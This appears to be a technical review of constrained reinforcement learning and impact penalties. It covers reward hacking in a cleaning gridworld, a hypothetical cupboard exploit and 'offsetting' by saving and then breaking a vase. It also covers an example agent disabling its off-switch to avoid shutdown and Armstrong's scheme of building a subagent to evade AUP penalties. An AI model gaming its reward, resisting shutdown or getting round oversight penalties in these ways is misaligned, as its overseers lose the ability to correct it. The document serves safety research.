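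A proof shows that the agent's long-run averages then satisfy every constraint with probability one, and that its reward is within a small margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy all the constraints with room to spare. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The test included no other reward, so it didn't measure how much the constraints might reduce performance.

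An agent that has already learned a response to every λ can also change its behaviour as soon as λ passes the switching point. With an ordinary adaptive multiplier, the policy has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run of the small monitoring task, λ for one region passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, and the debt kept growing in the meantime.

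The method has two drawbacks. The multiplier has to keep being updated after training, so the deployed agent still needs a working measurement of the constrained quantity. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, which suits a patrol schedule, but an agent that alternates between very risky and very cautious periods could meet it too.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show the policy a different number, the cost it has run up so far. They also penalise only runs that exceed the limit. For a run with total reward R and total cost D, the agent receives

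$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } D \le d, \\ R - \lambda D & \text{if } D > d. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent from the two-action example makes ten choices in a row with a total cost limit of 5. An ordinary penalty again makes it pick A every time or never. Under this rule, picking A five times earns 5 with no penalty, while picking it ten times earns 10 − 10λ. If λ is above 0.5, the agent does best by picking A five times and B five times. It doesn't need to flip a coin, because it can see how much of the cost limit is left.

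However, the rule changes the problem. If the agent makes a single choice with a limit of 0.5, any run that includes A is over the limit. A large λ then produces a policy that always picks B, although a limit on the average would allow A half the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite λ keeps every run within the limit, and that a large enough finite λ keeps the expected cost within it. Limiting each run is valuable if one bad run is a disaster, and it is the reverse of the failure in which a policy averages out its violations.

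The published version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), claims that raising its penalty guarantees a policy within the limit, unlike standard methods with an adaptive multiplier. But if training finds the true optimum, raising an ordinary penalty far enough also yields a permitted policy whenever one exists, by pushing the cost as low as it can go. The paper's penalty subtracts nothing below the limit, so the agent can use its whole allowance to earn reward.

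Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a grid in which an agent could reach its goal quickly by crossing pits, with an expected-cost limit that allowed about one pit. Their two algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 training episodes, while two earlier methods for constrained learning did not. Penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 worked, but a weight of 0.001 was hardly different from no penalty. The researchers list as a limitation that λ's starting value and lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

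### The case for stating a limit

Besides their mathematical argument against fixed penalties, Ramirez and colleagues object that finding the right penalty weight takes repeated training. In one of their examples, a neural network may keep at most half of its connections. Finding a weight that brought the network within one percentage point of that target took seven complete training runs, whereas a method with an adaptive multiplier needs one.

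Their strongest argument seems to be that an explicit limit makes people accountable for loosening it. Raising a limit from 25% to 30% is a visible decision that others can dispute. Reducing a penalty weight may have the same effect, but it passes for routine tuning and leaves no stated limit to check the result against. For example, the driving papers penalised crashes, but nobody had announced that one crash every few hundred metres would be acceptable.

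They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, and that penalties are fine for mere preferences. On the cosine example, their adaptive multiplier found the answer only with a controller that damped its swings. They also exempt penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. In the two-action example, such a penalty subtracts η(p − 0.5) when p is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, where η is a fixed weight. Any η above 1 makes the coin flip the unique best policy. But the algorithm then has to estimate the policy's overall expected cost, because it can't apply the penalty to each action separately.

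Tuning penalty weights by hand gets harder with several constraints because the weights interact. With five candidate values for each of four weights, there are 625 combinations to try. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each requirement its own limit and adaptive multiplier. They worked on video game characters, whose behaviour developers usually shape by repeatedly rewriting the reward. The paper describes that process as prone to reward hacking. Separate limits remove the need to guess weights, but each limit needs its own measured cost, and any of these costs can have a loophole.

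Researchers have not settled on adaptive multipliers since. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write that such methods are prone to violations and oscillation in practice. They return to a fixed weight on the excess and add a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off as the policy becomes safer, and a constant α sets its size. In the two-action example with a weight of 2, their formula gives p ≈ 0.43 when α is 0.1 and p ≈ 0.15 when α is 0.5, so the safer policy earns less reward. Their experiments show the same trade-off. Simulated robots ran fast while keeping to a speed constraint when α was 0.5, and robots on navigation tasks earned more reward but frequently broke the limit when α was 0.1.

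Some earlier versions of state augmentation impose an infinite penalty as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces this with a bounded reward adjustment, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the total constraint violation.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared fixed and adaptive weights for training simulated robots to keep working when an attacker slightly distorts their sensor readings. Existing methods add a robustness term with a fixed weight, which amounts to a constant multiplier. Andam and colleagues made the weight adaptive, then tested each trained robot against 2,328 attackers. For one existing method, the adaptive version raised the return under the worst kind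 of attack from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d. On Hopper, the return fell slightly, from 1,129 to 1,074.

The measured cost in this experiment was only an estimate, unlike in the one with torque limits. Training used a formula for how much reward an attack could remove, with some terms left out. Attacks on the trained policy then gave a second measurement, which it had not trained on. A stricter limit on the estimate did not always improve results under attack. When Andam and colleagues lowered the tolerated loss from 20% to 10% for another of their methods, its return on HalfCheetah under one kind of attack fell from 4,680 to 888. The drop could be due to unstable training, or to the policy satisfying the formula without becoming robust.

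## A cleaning robot whose penalty measures the gap exactly

The measured cost in those robustness experiments was only an estimate. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, avoids this problem with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot can fool its sensor, but the measured cost exactly equals the difference between what the sensor reports and what the robot has cleaned.

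### What can happen to a unit of dirt

The robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid in which four cells contain dirt and one holds a disposal bin. A run lasts 40 steps, and at each step the robot can move one cell, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt in its cell. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, and the robot must drop that unit in the bin before it can pick up another. The sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty, and a rug registers the same as a clean floor. The proxy gain is the rise in this count over a run. The true gain is the number of units that end up in the bin.

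Covering dirt raises the count as much as removing it and saves the trip to the bin. To check that the gap was real, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered everything always reached the maximum count of 24 (the bin's cell never counts) and delivered nothing. The policy that took dirt to the bin instead of covering it averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

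The penalty applies to two acts. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends. This gives each unit of dirt one of four outcomes:

| Outcome for one unit | Proxy gain | True gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left where it was | 0 | 0 | 0 |

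Osei's proof splits the dirt into the first three cases, and untouched dirt adds zero to everything. In every row the proxy gain is the sum of the other two numbers. The robot carries at most one unit at a time, so the single check at the end of the run catches every undelivered unit. Adding up the four units gives

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{cost}$$

for any policy and any run. If a designer also prevents the cost from ever exceeding some number K, it follows that

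$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - K.$$

The inequality holds in every run, not just on average, so good runs cannot offset bad ones. It does not stop the robot from giving up the task, because a robot that never moves has a proxy gain of zero and satisfies it. Enforcing a cap of K also takes slightly more than disabling the rug after K uses, since the robot may still be holding a unit at the end of the run. Each pickup would have to count against the cap until the robot delivers the unit.

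### What the trained robots did

Osei used a fixed penalty weight of λ = 2, so covering a unit earned 1 from the sensor and lost 2 to the penalty. The experiment did not train a robot with a cap, and it left adaptive multipliers, like the one in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, to future work. Both robots learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Both received small bonuses for approaching dirt or the bin, but neither received the true gain as a reward.

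| | No penalty | Penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Reported proxy gain | 2 | 3 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalty ended the covering but not the abandonment. The penalised robot covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, so it must have finished the run with a unit it had picked up and never delivered. Of the four units, it delivered two, was still carrying one and left one on the floor. Osei writes that the final policy is free of both concealment and abandonment, but the reported cost contradicts the claim about abandonment.

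The robot did not game the penalty, because the penalty correctly counted the missing unit. Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid, which would make the failure clumsiness. The training settings may also have weakened the penalty for abandoning dirt. Each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.95, so when the robot picks up dirt 20 steps before the end of the run, the final penalty of 2 counts as 2 × 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.72, less than the immediate reward of 1. The penalty outweighs that reward only in the last 13 steps, and the network's input does not include the time. Delivering the unit would still have earned more than abandoning it, so the discounting is at most part of the explanation.

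The figures reported for the unpenalised robot are inconsistent. At the start, 25 − 4 − 1 = 20 cells read as clean, so a gain of 2 should give a final count of 22, but the paper reports 23. The simplest explanation is that this robot, too, was holding a unit at the end, in which case its gain and its cost were both 3. That would fit Osei's statement that the unpenalised robot discovered both exploits. Osei finds that the identity holds exactly for the reported figures, but it would hold either way, since 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3. The proof establishes the identity, so the discrepancy casts doubt only on the record of what the unpenalised robot did.

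The comparison between the two robots also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised robot trained for 800 runs and the other for 500. Half of each batch of the penalised robot's training data came from 20 demonstrations by an honest policy, which Osei presents as part of the fix. Delivering dirt takes a long chain of correct actions that random exploration rarely produces, while covering it takes only one. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's true gain fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. So the penalty apparently removed the reward for covering, and the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver.

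These results all come from one author's preprint, with one trained robot of each kind on one layout. Osei does not claim that the fix would carry over to other layouts. The more serious limit is that Osei already knew both exploits when writing the penalty, and the environment was built to contain them.

### A hiding place that the penalty does not list

The following example is an illustration and not part of Osei's experiment. Suppose the robot has one more action, which pushes dirt under a cupboard where the sensor can't see it. The cell now reads as clean, nothing reaches the bin, and the penalty has no term for cupboards. If h is the number of units under the cupboard, the identity becomes

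$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{cost} + h.$$

A robot that pushes all four units under the cupboard has a proxy gain of 4, a cost of 0 and a true gain of 0. With a cap of K = 0, the old guarantee would imply a true gain of at least 4. The penalised reward adds up to 4, the same as for delivering everything, and the robot collects it sooner, so training would favour pushing the units under the cupboard. A larger λ changes nothing because it multiplies a cost of zero.

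This is gaming the penalty in the strict sense, and it follows the same pattern as Arbital's list of forbidden drugs. Detecting it would require knowing the true gain, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Even a harmless extra action can break the identity. If the robot could lift a rug and deliver the dirt that was under it, that unit would have a proxy gain of 1, a true gain of 1 and a cost of 1, so the cost would overstate the gap, which is 0. Osei acknowledges that the result depends on each unit having exactly one outcome, and leaves open which other environments allow an exact identity. Few real tasks are likely to allow one, because someone would have to list every way of satisfying the sensor.

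### When a proxy can never mislead

The cupboard example raises the more general question of how closely a proxy must match the true reward so that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may give equal scores to policies that the other separates. Two uninteresting kinds of pair meet this definition. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

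Their main theorem is that over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, there is no other way. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one reward is constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.)

The paper's cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. The proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always or never cleans each room, there are eight policies, and the proxy never scores a worse policy above a better one. At most it gives them equal scores, as with cleaning only the kitchen and doing nothing. Now let the robot act at random (an extension of the paper's example). Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.9, scores 0.9 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores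 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher although the owner prefers the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The general argument uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts (how often, on average, it takes each action in each state). If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, every policy is a point and every reward function increases steadily in one direction. When two reward functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, so they rank the policies at either end of that step in opposite orders. The argument needs only a little room to step in any direction, so the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains such a region, even if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

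The result is different for a finite set of policies, because the step may not end at a policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward into its opposite. Before any two policies switch order, some pair must be tied. At the first tie, the new reward ranks two policies equally that the original ranked differently, but it hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

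*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem is missing a condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a reward function can only rank one above the other or tie them, so any two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or disagree completely. The correction is minor, but even the corrected theorem offers little practical reassurance, because it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be one.

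A guarantee that covers a smaller set of policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two, the optimal policy for its repaired proxy and a reference policy. It proves that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on that pair, because the proxy's optimal policy is never worse than the reference under the true reward. The result does not cover the intermediate policies during training.

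*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the first theorem from rewards to simulators. If a simulator differs from reality enough to change the order of some policies, and doesn't give all policies the same score, it will rank some pair the wrong way round. This matters for penalties like the one on torque, which are exact only for the simulated robot. The paper also gives a condition that limits how large these errors can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.01 in total, and the agent looks no more than about 11 steps ahead. Then no policy can beat another by more than 1 point in the simulator and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality.

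### What the theorem means for a penalised reward

For any fixed λ, subtracting a penalty from a reward gives another reward, so the theorem applies to the penalised reward too. It ranks some pair of stochastic policies in the opposite order to the true reward, unless it is trivial or orders all of them exactly as the true reward does. A nontrivial penalised reward therefore meets this standard only if the penalty completely corrects how the original proxy orders policies.

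Osei's identity shows how rare and how odd such a correction would be. Substituting it into the penalised total gives

$$\text{proxy gain} - \lambda\,\text{cost} = \text{true gain} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{cost}.$$

At λ = 1 the penalised total equals the true gain, so the two are unhackable. (This ignores discounting, under which a pickup earns slightly more than the later delivery.) But the robot then loses no reward by covering dirt it won't have time to deliver, because the true reward counts only deliveries and treats hidden and visible dirt alike.

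At λ = 2, the weight Osei used, the pair is hackable. A robot that delivers two units and covers two gets a true gain of 2 and a penalised total of 0. A robot that delivers one unit and ignores the rest gets 1 on both. The second robot therefore scores higher under the penalised reward, although the first delivered more. This reversal does little harm, since delivering all four units is still the best policy under both rewards. Many designers would also prefer the second robot, because it leaves the remaining dirt visible instead of covering it.

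Hackability by itself is therefore a weak warning, as Skalse and colleagues accept. They are less worried about policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, because training is unlikely to find them if they are complicated. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting each by the chance that training will encounter it. The cupboard is much worse than Osei's λ = 2 by either test, because it gives a penalised total of 4 for a true gain of 0, and a robot could find it with a single action.

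They also list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. The theorem as stated does not cover a strict limit, since a limit is not a reward function. But the robot could still use the cupboard to get around the limit, because the limit applies to the same measured cost.

### Learning the constraint from an expert

If the weakness of Osei's penalty is that somebody had to list the exploits, one remedy is to infer the constraint from the behaviour of someone who respects it. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the designer can write down the task reward and has recordings of an expert, but cannot state what the expert is avoiding. Their illustration is an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The expert takes the longer way round, and the agent should conclude that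 something is wrong with the shorter one. (There is a lion on it.)

The method alternates between training a policy and training a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether a given action is permitted in a given state. The policy maximises the task reward while keeping the classifier's measure of forbidden behaviour below a very small limit, using the adaptive multiplier of Tessler and colleagues. The classifier then learns to give high scores to the expert's runs and low scores to the policy's. An extra term pushes all scores towards "permitted", so that the classifier forbids no more than is needed to explain the expert's behaviour.

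Anwar and colleagues tested this on reward hacking in a small environment called LapGridWorld. An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track on an 11 × 11 grid and earns 3 points each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants the agent to do laps, as the expert does, but an agent that maximises only the reward earns more than the expert by stepping back and forth at one dollar tile. The method used a single recorded run by the expert to train agents that matched the expert's performance, averaged over five repetitions. Anwar and colleagues counted violations with the true constraint, which the training algorithm never saw, so they would have seen any gaming.

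The test was easy, however. The agent has only two actions and the expert never goes anticlockwise, so the classifier has little to learn beyond avoiding that action. An adapted version of an existing imitation method did equally well.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers reused a learned constraint on new robots. They first taught a four-legged robot not to go too far backwards, then applied the learned constraint to a robot with a different body and task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their own method let the new robots perform at the expert's level. With constraints from the imitation method or a plain classifier, the robots never broke the true constraint but earned less reward than robots with no constraint. Those two learned constraints forbade too much, so the robots largely stopped doing the task.

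A learned constraint would be more likely than Osei's list to stop the policy from pushing dirt under the cupboard. If the policy began doing this, those runs would enter the classifier's next round of training, and the expert's runs would contain nothing like them. This works only while the classifier keeps learning alongside the policy. If someone freezes it and trains a new policy against it, as in the transfer test, it becomes a fixed measured cost again and may have loopholes of its own. The expert must also do everything that ought to be allowed, since the classifier may treat a harmless action as forbidden just because the expert didn't need it. Anwar and colleagues also note that their derivation assumes an environment without randomness and that their method handles only absolute prohibitions. The method therefore could not have learned a limit such as 25% average torque.

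## Penalties on side effects

Another proposal is to penalise the agent for changing the world, on the assumption that most kinds of damage are large changes. This requires neither a list of forbidden acts nor the recordings needed to learn a constraint from an expert. For example, a designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room would not have to specify that it should avoid breaking the vases along the way.

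Such a penalty still has to permit the changes that a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but only the eggs had to break. A strict ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette at any reward, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty:

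$$\hat r = r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>t+1</sub> is the state that follows. The measure d is how far s<sub>t+1</sub> differs from a baseline state s′<sub>t+1</sub>, and λ is the penalty's weight. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The designer has to choose the baseline and d, and researchers found loopholes in most early choices.

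### Counting lost options

One obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. If there is no way back, d takes its maximum value, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(\rho(s'; x) - \rho(s; x),\ 0\big).$$

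𝒮 is the set of all states, |𝒮| is the number of states, and x ranges over them. In a deterministic environment, the reachability ρ(s; x) is γ<sub>r</sub><sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of steps in the quickest route from s to x and γ<sub>r</sub> is 1 or slightly less. If the agent cannot get from s to x, ρ(s; x) is 0. Because of the maximum with 0, only losses of reachability add to the penalty.

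Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, taking γ<sub>r</sub> = 1. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four at the start. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it also breaks the second, it can no longer reach three of them, and d rises to 3/4 = 0.75.

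The measure hardly distinguishes breaking ten vases from breaking a hundred. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them puts a fraction 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup> of the states out of reach, which is 0.999 for ten and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest addressing this by giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, but then someone still has to tell the agent what matters.

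Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses n auxiliary reward functions R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub> besides the task reward R. It penalises actions that change how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could collect:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

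$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the largest discounted total of R<sub>i</sub> that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only R<sub>i</sub>. The denominator makes the penalty a proportion of everything the agent could attain after doing nothing.

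The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers. Breaking a machine in a factory hinders nearly every goal that involves the machine, probably including the goal the designer should have written down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals is therefore likely to preserve its ability to pursue that one.

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains in what the agent can attain, as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent that is about to be switched off from disabling the switch, because doing so lets it attain more than doing nothing would. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder the agent from making changes people want.

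### The vase on the conveyor belt

The most natural baseline is the state in which the agent started, but a penalty measured from that state also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has reason to take the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

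The penalty can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, which removes this incentive but creates another. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 for lifting it off. A run lasts 20 steps. For simplicity, the agent loses w at every step where the vase's condition differs from what it would have been without the agent. The agent lifts the vase off at step 2 and then has two options.

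- It can leave the vase safe. The vase differs from the baseline in steps 2 to 20, so the total is 50 − 19w.
- It can put the vase back, so that by step 6 the vase lies in pieces, just as it would have without the agent. The total is 50 − 4w.

With w = 1, saving the vase earns 31, while saving it and then breaking it earns 46. Changing the weight does not help. For any w between 0 and 12.5, the agent does best by collecting the reward and then breaking the vase. Above 12.5, it does best by never touching the vase, which then breaks anyway. Krakovna and colleagues call saving the vase and then breaking it "offsetting". This games the penalty in the strict sense, because the agent reduces its measured impact by doing the damage the penalty was supposed to prevent.

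The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. In the example, the agent is penalized w once for lifting the vase. It finishes with 50 − w if it then leaves the vase alone, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

This repair misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the comparison also starts from a world with the vase on the belt, so the breakage counts as something that would have happened anyway. Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be, using an example in which the agent must disable an off-switch within two steps to avoid shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with their usual discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once gives an attainable total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting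 one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250.

To catch such effects, both groups simulate doing nothing for a while from the state with the action and the state without it, then measure the difference between the simulated futures. Turner and colleagues measure it at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps.

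Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge one remaining flaw. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats does no extra damage compared with that baseline, so the penalty doesn't count it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that is hard to define without knowing the task.

### What the gridworlds tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on small grids. Their agents trained for 10,000 episodes using tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. They scored behaviour on a scale hidden from the agent, where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 the bad one, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

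An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the sushi score to 0. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability with γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.99 lowered the vase score to 0. In these two worlds, a badly designed penalty caused harm that the unpenalised agent mostly avoided. The third world contained a box that the agent could push irreversibly into a corner. There the unpenalised agent scored 0, and both measures raised the score to nearly 1. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

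For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer with a new task would not have that score.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds and 30 random auxiliary rewards. In each world the agent can do one bad thing: wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, save a vase and then let it break, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

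| Agent | Worlds in which it misbehaved |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP with imagined futures | none |
| AUP without imagined futures | off-switch |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | vase |
| AUP, losses only | off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | off-switch, vase |

Each part of the design matters. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world, which supports the idea that different goals depend on the same options.

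The penalty weight λ still had to be chosen carefully. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing then equals the denominator it is divided by, so finishing earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

The full version of AUP searched hard for loopholes, in the sense that it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. With five possible actions, it had to find the best of 5<sup>9</sup>, or about two million, sequences. But the worlds were tiny and episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so there was little to find. The version without a model learned from 6,000 episodes, at most 120,000 steps.

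### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, had already introduced a larger test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more work before anyone could use them in such large, changing worlds.

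*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a penalty on side effects. The agent sees a 25 × 25 window around itself and can move, create or destroy cells next to it, or do nothing. It earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward ignores green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent, and they did not show the agent this score.

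The environment had billions of states, so the researchers could not give each one a random reward. Instead, the agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A second network then trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain. Finally, the agent trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The AUP agent and the comparison agent both used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the comparison agent trained on the task reward alone.

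| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced damage on every task but did not eliminate it, and reward clearly fell on only one task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, since the agent learned faster after the penalty took effect. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated, by contrast, that avoiding side effects must reduce performance.

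A cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differed from the start, protected green cells better than AUP on two of the three tasks where little changes unless the agent acts, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. The penalty again uses the starting state as its baseline, so it grows as new cells appear, whatever the agent does.

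These scores show no sign that the agent gamed AUP. The remaining damage may mean that the penalty was too light, or that one learned number missed part of what happened to the green cells. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised the researchers, although using more had helped in the small grids. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

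The search was much longer than in the gridworlds, but a complete run took only about eight hours on one graphics card. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing after 380 million games, so 3.9 million steps of training is weak evidence that a penalty has no loopholes. The researchers also tested the agents mostly in the eight environments used for training, though AUP still did less damage than PPO in a separate test with a new environment every episode.

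### Acting through a second robot

The agents in these worlds had nothing they could use to build a machine. Stuart Armstrong's February 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes what might happen if an agent could build one.

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain. Armstrong imagines a robot that earns its task reward at a blue button and has one auxiliary reward for reaching a red button. Parts for a second robot lie nearby. The first robot assembles them and gives the second robot a fixed program: stay out of the way if the first heads for the red button, and otherwise pursue the first robot's task by any means. While it builds, its own route to the red button gets neither longer nor shorter, so in Armstrong's example there is no penalty. Afterwards it does nothing, forever. Putting a = ∅ into the formula gives

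$$\text{Penalty}(s, \varnothing) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| = 0,$$

whatever the second robot gets up to.

Imagined futures partly close this gap. If the first robot does nothing in them, the second robot can't tell them from reality, so it has to behave in reality as it would in the comparison. But it can still do things that the first robot would be penalized for doing. Suppose the auxiliary discount is 0.9, the first robot starts five steps from the red button, and the short way to the blue button passes right beside the red one. If the first robot takes the short way, the value it can attain rises from 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59 at the start to 0.9 when it is one step from the red button, and the penalty would count this gain of 0.31. If the second robot takes the short way instead, the first is still five steps from the red button and can still attain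 only 0.59.

This works only if the first robot gives up control. If it could order the second one onto the red button, it would be one step from the reward again. The first robot must also keep its own abilities. If it gave away its legs, for example, it couldn't reach the red button and would be penalized for the loss. Armstrong concludes that a second agent mostly defeats penalties on gaining power but not penalties on losing it. This is worse for AUP, which was supposed to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability. His more general version needs no second robot. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can lower it by restricting its own later choices. A robot that blocks itself from turning can walk straight past the red button, since it could no longer turn towards the button.

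One commenter objected that the program is circular. It depends on which move is best for the red button, but that depends on what the second robot will do. Armstrong replied that the second robot can be programmed to make way whenever the first robot moves, which makes walking to the button the best route by construction. That seems to answer the objection for his example.

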